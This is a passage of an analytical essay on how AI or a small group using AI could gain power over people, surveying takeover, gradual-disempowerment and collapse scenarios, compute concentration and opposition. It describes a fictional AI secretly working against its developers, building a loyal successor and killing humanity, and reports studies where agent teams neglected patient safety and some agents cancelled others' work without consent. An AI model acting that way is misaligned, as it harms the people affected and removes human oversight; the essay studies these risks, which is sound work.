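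Both sides say they want people to remain in control, and both sell systems that take over more and more work. Amodei's distinction is clear enough for a car but hard to apply inside a government. Software can calculate a benefit debt from start to finish, and Robodebt governed people by doing so. A 2024 essay by Amodei comes closer to describing AI that governs, since it mentions a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward, perhaps based on human values. Neither his distinction nor his rivals' quoted statements identify which public decisions must stay with people.

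### Delegation, courts, elections and consent

Some laws limit which decisions a government may delegate to machines. European data protection law generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a machine alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects, though there are exceptions. An agency could try to get around this by having an official approve every result, but the EU's highest court made that harder in 2023. It ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally makes the choice. Courts that examine how decisions are made in practice can close much of the gap between legal and actual authority.

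Courts are slow, however, and need someone to bring a case. Robodebt ran for about four years before the government gave in. An AI system could make millions of decisions in that time, and a government might find them very hard to undo. Courts also rely on officials to carry out their rulings. If an agency no longer employs anyone who can process claims, a judge who orders it to stop using an AI would also stop the payments.

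Elections can remove the politicians who delegated too much, but voters also weigh many other issues. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 after the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. Two months later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party again won the most seats. In Australia, a change of government in 2022 did lead to a full public inquiry into Robodebt. A new government can order an inquiry quickly, but it needs years to rebuild a department that has lost its experienced staff.

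An AI would also need people to accept its decisions. In the 1980s the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents and found that their belief in the legitimacy of the authorities was a better predictor of whether they obeyed the law than their fear of getting caught. People cared a great deal about fair treatment, including whether anyone listened to them. An AI might do well by this standard because it could hear every complaint at length and give reasons, which makes legitimacy a weaker barrier than it appears.

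Public resistance to AI making government decisions is likely to last longest where the stakes are highest. Most people may not care whether software or a clerk issued their parking permit. But if an AI ruled on a disputed election, the losing side would want to know who had trained it, and might not find any developer acceptable.

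## How do the main scenarios combine the four channels?

For AI or its owners to hold power over everyone, gains in one channel have to produce gains in others. A company that automates its purchasing, for example, does not gain control of an army by doing so. *Conversion* is the use of power in one channel to gain power in another, as when the East India Company spent its trading profits on soldiers. Writers on AI risk disagree about which conversions matter most and whether anyone has to intend them.

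### Scenarios in which someone seeks power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith splits the case that AI could take over into six claims about the years up to 2070. The claims concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people. He gives each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

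| Claim | Probability | Channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | None yet |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | Mainly economic; also military and political where states compete |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | None; this concerns the technology |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Any |
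| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | All four |
| That outcome destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | None; this is a value judgment |

The probabilities multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. AI has advanced so much since then that the first two claims now look close to certain. Setting both to 100% and keeping the other four unchanged also gives about 10%.

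Only the fifth claim is about how AI would come to dominate a whole society. The tasks Carlsmith has in mind include persuasion and business, military and political strategy, so they touch all four channels. But skill at military strategy gives an AI no power until an army takes its advice. In Carlsmith's account, the gains of many separate systems could add up, so no single system has to win everything. That makes the claim easier to satisfy, although the systems might get in each other's way.

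Carlsmith focuses on AI that seeks power because it would resist correction, unlike radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop the people cleaning it. A system with no interest in power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why people wouldn't notice and fix the problem in time.

The argument depends heavily on motive, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks its defenders have not established one. Power is useful for many goals, but that does not mean an agent will pursue it, let alone disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad could use more money, for example, but would not rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An AI would have to care very little about such things to be willing to disempower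 everyone permanently.

Thorstad also told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect all living people with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system can give the right answer in a conversation and still act differently when it has a budget and a deadline. Thorstad accepts that an AI with harmful goals might have reason to hide them. Even so, anyone who predicts a takeover has to explain why the AI would want power almost regardless of the consequences, and the usefulness of power doesn't explain that.

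*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, is much more specific about the steps. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate its own AI research, which gives it more power through the economic channel. In autumn 2027 its staff find evidence that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In one of the two endings, they keep using it because a Chinese rival is only months behind.

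Agent-4 then designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The successor gains political influence by persuading a small audience, the committee and much of the government. Officials let it direct special economic zones, where robots build factories, weapons and more robots. The American and Chinese systems also negotiate a sham peace deal that serves the AIs. The AI waits until 2030, when it no longer needs human workers, to kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

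This order fits Kokotajlo's view that conquest is mostly diplomacy. The AI uses force last, and until then it depends on people who could still stop it. OpenAI's agents already complete many of the research tasks that staff give them, so the opening step has partly happened. There is no comparable evidence for the later step in which officials let a system they have reason to distrust run an economy.

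In the other ending, the committee stops using Agent-4 and researchers build safer systems. Humanity survives, but a handful of people control a superintelligence. They would be well placed to carry out the kind of small-group seizure of power that Forethought describes. They would need fewer conversions between channels than an AI would, and would mainly need AI to replace people who might refuse to help.

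### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power even if no AI tried to take it. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* quoted a researcher who called this “a civilization-scale problem”.

The argument starts from the question of why institutions serve people at all. One reason is that people deliberately control them, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions have needed people in order to function. Employers need healthy, trained workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. A song or a religion spreads only if enough people like it to pass it on. These needs work in people's favour even when the manager or minister in charge cares little about their welfare.

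AI could weaken this arrangement in several steps:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better alternative to people in almost every role, including those of worker, adviser, artist and companion.
2. Companies, agencies and other organizations that choose AI outperform those that keep people, so leaders who resist lose their positions or their customers.
3. Institutions go on pursuing profit, revenue or popularity, but they can now achieve these without keeping most people healthy, educated or content.
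4. The deliberate controls weaken as well. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to voters, and people without wages have little influence as customers.
5. People try to use whichever institutions still serve them to protect the rest, but the same pressures have reached those institutions too.

The last step is their answer to Carlsmith's puzzle about why people would not simply fix the problem. Suppose voters persuade a government to require companies to keep human staff. Companies that would profit from replacing their staff pay for a campaign against the law, and AI-made news and entertainment gets people used to the idea of AI workers. If parliament repeals the law, the companies earn more and can spend more on the next campaign. Regulation could also backfire, because a government strong enough to control AI companies could use the companies' technology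 to watch its citizens and govern without their help.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss economies, cultures and states but do not treat military power as a separate system, which is a gap by Mann's standards. A government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes might still need soldiers to disperse protesters, and the soldiers could refuse. The gradual scenario therefore requires either that AI also replace much of the army and police, or that people never resist on a scale that would call for force. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the related criticism that gradual scenarios leave out people who challenge AI.

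It is also uncertain which system would weaken first. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* suggests that people's ability to judge information may already have declined enough to affect what they delegate to AI. In that case, the ideological channel would have been open before AI entered most workplaces. The paper contrasts this view with a model of Sahoo's, in which people judge information well at first and lose that ability only as they come to depend on AI. The most useful evidence for deciding between the two accounts would show whether people's judgment declined before or after they began to delegate on a large scale.

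### Relative and absolute losses

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment from *absolute* disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking share of the wealth and less say in what happens. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that produces more than ever. The earlier example of AI that replaces labour fairly easily showed relative disempowerment, since wages rose while workers' share of income fell.

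Some people think a loss of relative power is not necessarily bad. In a reply to Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett points out that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The industrial revolution reduced the aristocracy's influence, and few people today regret that.

The comparison is helpful, but aristocracies declined in different ways. Many British aristocrats kept their estates and lived well under governments they no longer dominated. Russia's nobles lost their land in the 1917 revolution, and many fled or died. Once a group has lost most of its relative power, its absolute welfare depends on how others decide to treat it. Aristocrats could also take jobs or go into business when their privileges ended. If AI replaced people in every occupation, they would not have that option and would depend on property, public payments or goodwill.

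### Collapse without a new ruler

Slow damage could also end in a disaster from which nobody gains power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts *decisive* risk, in which a superintelligence suddenly causes a catastrophe, with *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller AI-related harms make society fragile and a further shock then causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. In the ideological channel, fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. In the economic channel, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Governments use AI to watch their citizens, who censor themselves in response. Criminals break into household devices, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

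Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. People distrust official information so much that governments struggle to restore order or cooperate with each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, in which desperate states may use AI weapons without legal limits.

In this scenario, people lose much of their collective power, Mann's term for what they can achieve together. Unlike in a takeover, no AI or small group gains distributive power, meaning control over them. The scenario is also a good reason to include ideology in the analysis. Kasirzadeh concentrates on economic, political and military subsystems, but distrust plays a large part in turning a blackout into a collapse.

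One objection is that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But connections also let less damaged regions send help, and world output passed its 2019 level in 2021. The pandemic is therefore better evidence that shocks spread quickly than that their damage would be permanent. A weakened society could still be easier to take over, as Florence was for the Medici because of its war debts.

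### The scenarios side by side

| Scenario | First channel entered | Step that carries most weight | Human cooperation still required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith's power-seeking AI | Probably economic, as companies deploy AI for profit | The gains of separate systems add up to control over nearly everyone | People deploy the systems and supply whatever work AI cannot do |
| *AI 2027*, takeover ending | Economic, through automated AI research | Officials keep using an AI they have reason to distrust | Officials' trust and workers' labour, until robots can replace the workers |
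| Small-group seizure | Economic or political, depending on what the group already controls | Armed forces obey or stand aside | The group's members, and any soldiers and technicians AI cannot replace |
| Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment | Usually economic, though culture could come first | Institutions that no longer need people stop serving them | At first, millions of people who choose AI; later, very little |
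| Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk | Several at once | Separate failures combine into a collapse that nobody can repair | None to keep anyone in power, because nobody rules |

In most of these scenarios, AI would most likely enter through the economy, because companies pay for it and adopt it willingly. But the most important step usually comes later, when somebody has to turn wealth or technical skill into control over governments and armies.

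### When conversion works and when it fails

Money is often hard to convert into political power. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries and won only American Samoa. In 2024 Elon Musk spent over $250 million to help elect Donald Trump, who already had the support of a party and tens of millions of voters. Musk then had great influence over federal agencies for a few months. When the two men quarrelled in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. Money seems to buy the most influence when it goes to someone who already has political support, but that person may later take the influence back.

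Military force can also fail to produce political control. In March 1920, troops seized Berlin for Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing German official. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and workers held a general strike. His government collapsed after four days. If AI agents had run the ministries and the bank, the outcome might have depended on who could give them instructions.

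AI may have less need than people do to convert one kind of power into another. A bank, a ministry and an army can all use copies of the same model, but they cannot all employ the same official full-time. A company that supplies all three would have some influence in the economic, political and military channels at once. This would help an AI take over only if the copies pursued a common aim, or if one of them could give the others orders. It would help the company's owners if they could secretly change every copy.

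Some people argue that economic, ideological and military power all depend on political power. Courts decide who owns a factory, and governments command most soldiers and can ban a media platform. Anyone who gains wealth, followers or weapons therefore needs the state's help to keep them, or at least its tolerance. This describes slow scenarios in countries with strong governments well. It fits the end of *AI 2027* badly, because an AI that can kill everyone does not need courts to protect its property. The argument is also weaker across borders, since one government's ban does little against an AI that another government protects.

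A simple calculation shows why conversion matters so much. Suppose AI starts with 10 units of economic influence and no political influence. Each year, each channel keeps a share *r* of the influence AI had there and gains 30% of the influence AI had in the other:

next year's economic influence = *r* × economic + 0.3 × political

next year's political influence = *r* × political + 0.3 × economic

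| Year | Economic and political influence if each keeps 80% | Total | Economic and political influence if each keeps 60% | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0 and 0.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 and 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 8.0 and 3.0 | 11.0 | 6.0 and 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 7.3 and 4.8 | 12.1 | 4.5 and 3.6 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 and 6.0 | 13.3 | 3.8 and 3.5 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 13.0 and 13.0 | 25.9 | 1.7 and 1.7 | 3.5 |

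When each channel keeps 80% of its influence each year and conversion adds 30%, total influence grows by 10% a year (0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1). Without conversion, it would shrink by 20% a year. If resistance from voters, courts and competitors cuts the share each channel keeps to 60%, total influence shrinks by 10% a year even with conversion. The two channels also become almost equal within a few years, so it soon stops mattering which one AI entered first.

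Limiting conversion in one direction could be enough. If political influence still produced economic influence at a rate of 30%, but economic influence produced political influence at less than about 13%, the total would eventually shrink even with 80% retention. Strict limits on political spending might therefore help a lot even if governments kept favouring AI companies.

The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure influence this precisely. The least realistic assumption may be that resistance stays constant. If AI's growing influence made resistance harder, the share that each channel kept could rise from 60% to above 70%, and the decline would turn into growth. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism* describes thresholds of this kind. A member of a cult may become too isolated to leave, and a country at war may lose too many factories to make weapons. People usually cross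 such a threshold well before the final defeat, and they can rarely tell at the time.

### Would people in charge let this happen?

Critics of the gradual scenario doubt that powerful people would give up their power so easily. Shareholders, directors and ministers generally want to keep their positions and will vote accordingly. Each could have an AI representative that served only that person, read every contract and warned of any change that would weaken their control. If it predicted that a new way of running a company would leave the directors powerless, they would choose another. If some organizations escaped their owners' control anyway, the rest of society could take those organizations to court.

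The critics assume that developers can make AI loyal to its user. If developers fail, the critics would worry more about an AI takeover. If only a few people get loyal AI, they would worry more about a small group seizing power. They think gradual disempowerment describes the danger poorly in either case.

Defenders reply that leaders have less freedom than this suggests. A chief executive who refuses to automate can lose the job to someone who will. Politicians who worry mostly about the next election may feel powerful while they hand over one decision after another. An AI adviser that strictly obeys the law might tell a citizen that the government needs radical reform, then decline to help with anything that could destabilize it.

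The two sides also disagree about competition. Suppose company A tells its AI to make the company as powerful as possible, while company B adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. Defenders expect A to win, although A's people may no longer control the company. Critics answer that B's AI could compete in the same way and let people decide how to use the proceeds.

Much depends on whether keeping humans in control reduces B's resources repeatedly or only once. If it reduces them by 5% every year relative to A's, B will have about 8% as much as A after 50 years. If it reduces them by 5% once, B will still have 95% as much. The software company that He and colleagues studied offers a little evidence for a recurring loss, because it let human review decline as AI wrote more code. But its executives had ordered the increase in output and could have reversed the policy, so they had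 not lost control of the company.

The objection is a convincing reason to expect that some people would keep power, but it is much less reassuring for everyone else. An AI representative can protect a shareholder's shares, but a person with no shares and no job has mainly a vote to protect, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why that vote might lose its influence. Gradual disempowerment could then leave a few people in charge, much as a seizure of power by a small group would, though none of them had planned it.

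### Why an off switch may not be enough

In *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), Gideon Futerman argues that humanity could lose power permanently even if AI systems always let people shut them down. The piece summarizes a project on which Kulveit and three of his co-authors were mentors. Futerman defines permanent disempowerment as a state in which humanity can no longer meaningfully influence the condition or direction of civilization, and describes eight ways to reach it.

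Two scenarios concern the people AI serves, who might be very few or might voluntarily hand their power to AI. Three others concern AI's goals and its place in society. Power-seeking AI could take over, laws could lock in AI's position, or an AI-driven culture could change what people value. The remaining three apply even if each system does what its users want. Shutting AI down may cost too much, a human veto may make an organization uncompetitive, and people may never coordinate well enough to act.

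If a country's hospitals, power grid and food deliveries all depend on AI, its government may have a working off switch and still never use it, because thousands of people would die in the first week. A company could switch off its own agents more safely, but it might then be too slow to compete, as a pump maker might be if it went back to using human buyers. Competing companies might all prefer less automation but be unable to cut back individually.

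A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* takes nearly the opposite view, that *corrigible* AI would solve the problem. Corrigible AI accepts correction from people, and the commenter means a strong form that works almost as an extension of its user. This is a good answer to the risk that AI will pursue its own goals, but it does little about concentrated power, because AI that faithfully serves a dictator makes the dictator stronger. It also wouldn't necessarily help competing companies agree on a limit, although their AI systems could make the negotiations easier.

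*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls a loss of meaningful influence "permanent" only if people have no realistic way of ever restoring it. The loss can be permanent even if people keep formal authority. But it is not permanent just because shutting down the AI would do great harm. The country in the example could spend twenty years training doctors, grid operators and drivers, then switch its AI off with much less harm.

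The loss is more likely to be permanent when several of Futerman's pathways occur together. If the law protected AI-run companies from closure, and the few people who profited from them also controlled an automated police force, those people could stop the training programme before it had produced enough doctors. Voters could still repeal the law if their legislators needed their support, so it would be safer to reduce the dependence on AI while elections mattered.

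## What limits AI in every channel?

Persuading voters and allocating ammunition involve different bottlenecks, but three limits apply to AI in every channel. AI runs on chips that somebody has to make, house and supply with electricity. If Mann is right that power requires organization, AI systems could hold power only if they worked together reliably. And people who dislike what AI is doing may resist while they still have the means.

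### Chips, electricity and their owners

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these figures for November:

| Data centre | Owner | Main users | Power available for computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 megawatts |
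| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | SpaceX, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 megawatts |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 megawatts |

The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the real order of these three could easily be different. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

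Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It also estimates that the total capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, doubling about every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

A few companies own most of this hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) at the end of 2025, and Anthropic 1.2 million, nearly all of them rented.

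### Is concentrated AI easier to stop or to command?

Ownership of AI hardware is much more concentrated than its location. All the world's AI hardware draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so even New Carlisle probably accounts for only a few per cent of that power. Someone who wanted to stop most AI by cutting power lines would have to find a great many sites, while a government with authority over the five companies would only need to order them to stop.

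The same government could order the companies to keep their machines running for its own use and cut off everyone else. Concentration therefore helps people stop an AI that has escaped control, but it also helps a small group that wants to seize power with AI's help. It may matter less for gradual disempowerment, where the difficulty is that nobody wants to accept the losses from switching the machines off.

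The separation between the companies that own data centres and those that develop AI models gives some protection against a small group seizing power. If Anthropic's executives tried to use their best model for a coup, Amazon could shut down the machines in New Carlisle. Amazon would need access to Anthropic's model to misuse it. But a cloud company may not know what its customers are running, and it earns a lot of money from them. The safest arrangement would probably let each of several parties stop a data centre, but require them to agree before anyone could repurpose it. Any of those parties could still abuse its power by stopping a system that hospitals need.

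Stopping a particular company's model is also easier than stopping AI in general. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with suitable computers can keep a copy. In spring 2026 the best of these models were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If the five largest owners of the world's hardware shut theirs down, these copies would keep running on the remaining 29%, some of it in countries that had not agreed to the shutdown.

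New chips are harder to make elsewhere. Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, lacks enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. An AI that held a data centre by force would face a similar problem a few years later, when its chips began to fail and it had no factory to make replacements.

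Progress in AI reduces the hardware needed for a given task. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If that continued, the same work would need about a tenth of the computing capacity after four years, and an escaped AI would be easier to hide. But AI would still need chip factories and power stations, and it would depend on people to run them unless AI-controlled robots could run the whole supply chain, from the mines onwards.

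### Nine copies of one model, and a goal nobody owned

Cortés's soldiers had strong reasons to stick together. Copies of an AI model have identical weights, which might be an even better basis for cooperation. Companies already run AI agents in teams, so researchers can observe whether it is.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same jobs, all running the same Claude model. One job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27. Treating 27 people at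 $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

In the basic version of the team, a manager agent divided the job into eight parts and gave each to a different programmer. The teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The difference was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the two weakest.

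A second job did not show the same pattern of teamwork becoming less safe as models improve. The agents had to build a news recommender that attracted readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17 points. A developer could not have predicted either result from the model's general ability or its behaviour when working alone.

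Srinivasan and colleagues then had another AI read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it would miss sick patients, or to fix the problem if they noticed it. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, and it is common in human groups. The three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis job. They explained much less of the gap on the news job, where they consistently accounted for part of it with only one model.

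Having agents chat in groups and review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for everyone.

These failures are only mildly reassuring about an AI takeover. The teams produced working software but neglected a goal outside each member's assignment. If they had been told to gain control of a bank, that goal would have been part of their assignments. The results are more worrying for gradual disempowerment, because they describe an organization that can do its job while none of its members looks after the people it harms.

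### When each agent serves a different person

A whole economy of AI agents would have no common manager. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested something closer to this in 77 scenarios in which several people needed the same limited resource. They compared one agent that served everybody with a team in which each person had their own agent. The results for Claude Opus 5, one of the stronger models they used, were as follows:

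| Shared resource | One agent for everybody | Separate agents that could communicate | A change that helped the team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overnight budget for AI use | 64% of the best possible result | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value, which beat the single agent except in the largest teams |
| Queue for adding code changes to a product | 92% of the best possible result | 81% | A lead agent, a common order of priority and an early decision to drop the last change (97%) |
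| Calendar of a fully booked clinic | 84.3% of urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | Firmer instructions about booking (95.3%) |
| Group meal orders and travel bookings | Honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the team did | | Blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages |

Larger teams of agents often did less. In the budget scenarios, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5's agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. By contrast, some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, which Opus 5 never did.

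Communication also failed because agents sometimes acted before reading their messages. An agent placing a group order had nearly always been sent the special request beforehand, but in a third to a half of runs it ordered without having read it.

Paliskara and colleagues had AI judges decide whether agents had consented and whether they had made things up, but did not compare the judges' decisions with human ones. The main results do not depend on those judgments, because the software environments recorded who got what. But each agent worked for a different person, so the experiments cannot show how agents would behave if they all wanted the same thing.

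### Would copies share aims and coordinate?

Whether copies of a model share an aim depends on where the aim comes from. If it comes from their instructions, copies can easily be opponents. A pump company may instruct one copy to buy castings at a low price, while the foundry instructs another to sell them at a high one. If training has put the aim into the model, as in Forethought's scenario of secret loyalties, every copy has it from the start, so nobody needs to recruit them.

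Even copies with the same aim have to coordinate, and being identical can make this harder. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services that could complete eight requests in total. If all the agents chose independently, using the same optimal probability, they would complete 7.4 requests on average. In some groups all nine agents received the same random number, while in others each agent received a different one. With two models, the groups with different numbers used the services markedly better, although the prompts and the overall popularity of each service were almost the same. Agents with identical information tended to crowd into the same service.

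Identical agents should therefore find it easier to act in unison than to divide up work. Acting in unison might be enough to carry out a coup, but to run a country afterwards, the agents would have to take on different roles. Someone would have to assign those roles.

Developers already know how to assign roles to very large teams of AI agents. Paliskara and colleagues mention that many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They also cite reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a public German wiki in spring 2026, which shows that agents can cause trouble together outside a laboratory. Neither case involved governing people, but both make it risky to assume that AI systems can't work well together.

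Poor coordination will probably not limit AI for long. In three of the four environments that Paliskara and colleagues used, a lead agent or better instructions let teams outperform the single agent in at least some conditions. Companies also have a commercial reason to train agents that cooperate well. Greater general ability alone may not solve the problem, since the most capable model in Srinivasan and colleagues' study had both the largest and the smallest gap.

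A team of agents with a leader is also easier for people to control than a team without one. Its owners can watch the leader's messages, or take away the leader's tools and leave the other agents without direction. A crowd of separately owned agents has no single point where people can intervene, though it would also have more trouble pursuing a plan.

### Does opposition grow along with AI?

In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people try to regulate AI, but its influence over politics and culture defeats the attempt. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that this scenario and Kasirzadeh's include only feedback that makes matters worse, which is half of what normally happens when a technology disrupts a society. He also expects *negative feedback*, in which the advance of AI provokes people into slowing it down.

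The earlier model of conversion between channels, in the version where AI's total influence grew by 10% a year, can show how much this matters. Suppose instead that each unit of influence provokes enough opposition to lower that growth rate by half a percentage point:

growth rate = 10% − 0.5% × total influence

Influence still grows from 10 units, but more and more slowly, and levels off at 20. If opposition is half as strong, influence levels off at 40. Under Jedlička's assumption, the question is whether AI's influence settles at a level people can live with. Under Kulveit and colleagues' assumption, each gain in influence weakens the opposition, and nothing in the model stops the growth. The numbers are invented, but the two sides do disagree about whether the second term in the equation should have a minus sign.

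Jedlička includes the minus sign mainly because people can mobilize against AI. They act on what they believe AI is doing to them, even if they are wrong. When a company lays off staff, the political effect depends more on whom the public blames than on whether AI actually replaced them. Organizers can then turn a shared grievance into a movement. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, and a resistance of people it has displaced. Many of these would be skilled professionals, who may be harder to sideline than earlier victims of automation because they already know how to organize. Hollywood's writers, for example, won limits on the use of AI after a strike in 2023.

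His other important mechanism is uneven adoption. The European Union has strong rules on employment and AI, China's ruling party tightly controls companies, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. AI could therefore replace most office workers in one country while another restricted it. All of humanity would then be less likely to lose power at once, and people elsewhere could see what had happened to the first country.

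Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which the expectation of extremely powerful AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development, even if such AI does not yet exist. He does not estimate how likely this is, and he accepts that opposition might fail. A government that crushed a revolt could end up stronger, and AI could spread gradually for years before any revolt began.

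However, competition could overcome resistance to AI. If one country protects its office workers, companies in another can offer the same services more cheaply, and the first country's companies lose business until it drops the protections. Uneven adoption would then spread AI, because other countries would have to keep up with those that resisted least.

The historical evidence for this reply is mixed. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines that threatened their trades. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, soldiers suppressed the movement, and the machines spread. But English farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in 1830 were more successful, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged theirs the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century. They succeeded perhaps partly because a threshing machine saved a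 farmer little when winter labour was so cheap. If so, competition overcomes resistance when a technology gives its users a large advantage, and more capable AI would give its users a larger one.

### What opposition achieved in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for all customers, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic received the order that afternoon and had taken the models offline by the evening.

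Anthropic and the government disagreed about the reason for the controls. Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding" and objected that it did not specify any security concern. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that an official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the release. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

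The episode shows that the American government can make a leading developer withdraw a model within hours, even when the company disagrees. But this was an unusually easy test, because Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week and hardly anyone could have come to depend on it. The order also bypassed the "transparent, fair, clear" process that Anthropic said such decisions should follow. In Mann's terms, the government used despotic as well as infrastructural power, and a president who wanted exclusive access to the best AI could use both in the same way.

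Local opposition to data centres works more slowly but involves many more people. According to Data Center Watch, which tracks such campaigns, opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects between late March and June 2025. In November 2025, after a campaign about rising bills, Georgia's voters replaced two Republican members of the commission that regulates electricity companies. After the Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, Reuters reported that investors were worried about slower data-centre construction.

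So far, opponents seem to have moved data centre projects more often than they have stopped the expansion. Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data centre in August 2025, and the developer then pursued it outside the city. Meanwhile, the record for the largest site kept rising. This roughly fits the competition argument within a country, where developers can replace one county with another. They would find it harder to relocate if a whole state or country refused, or if power companies everywhere ran short of capacity.

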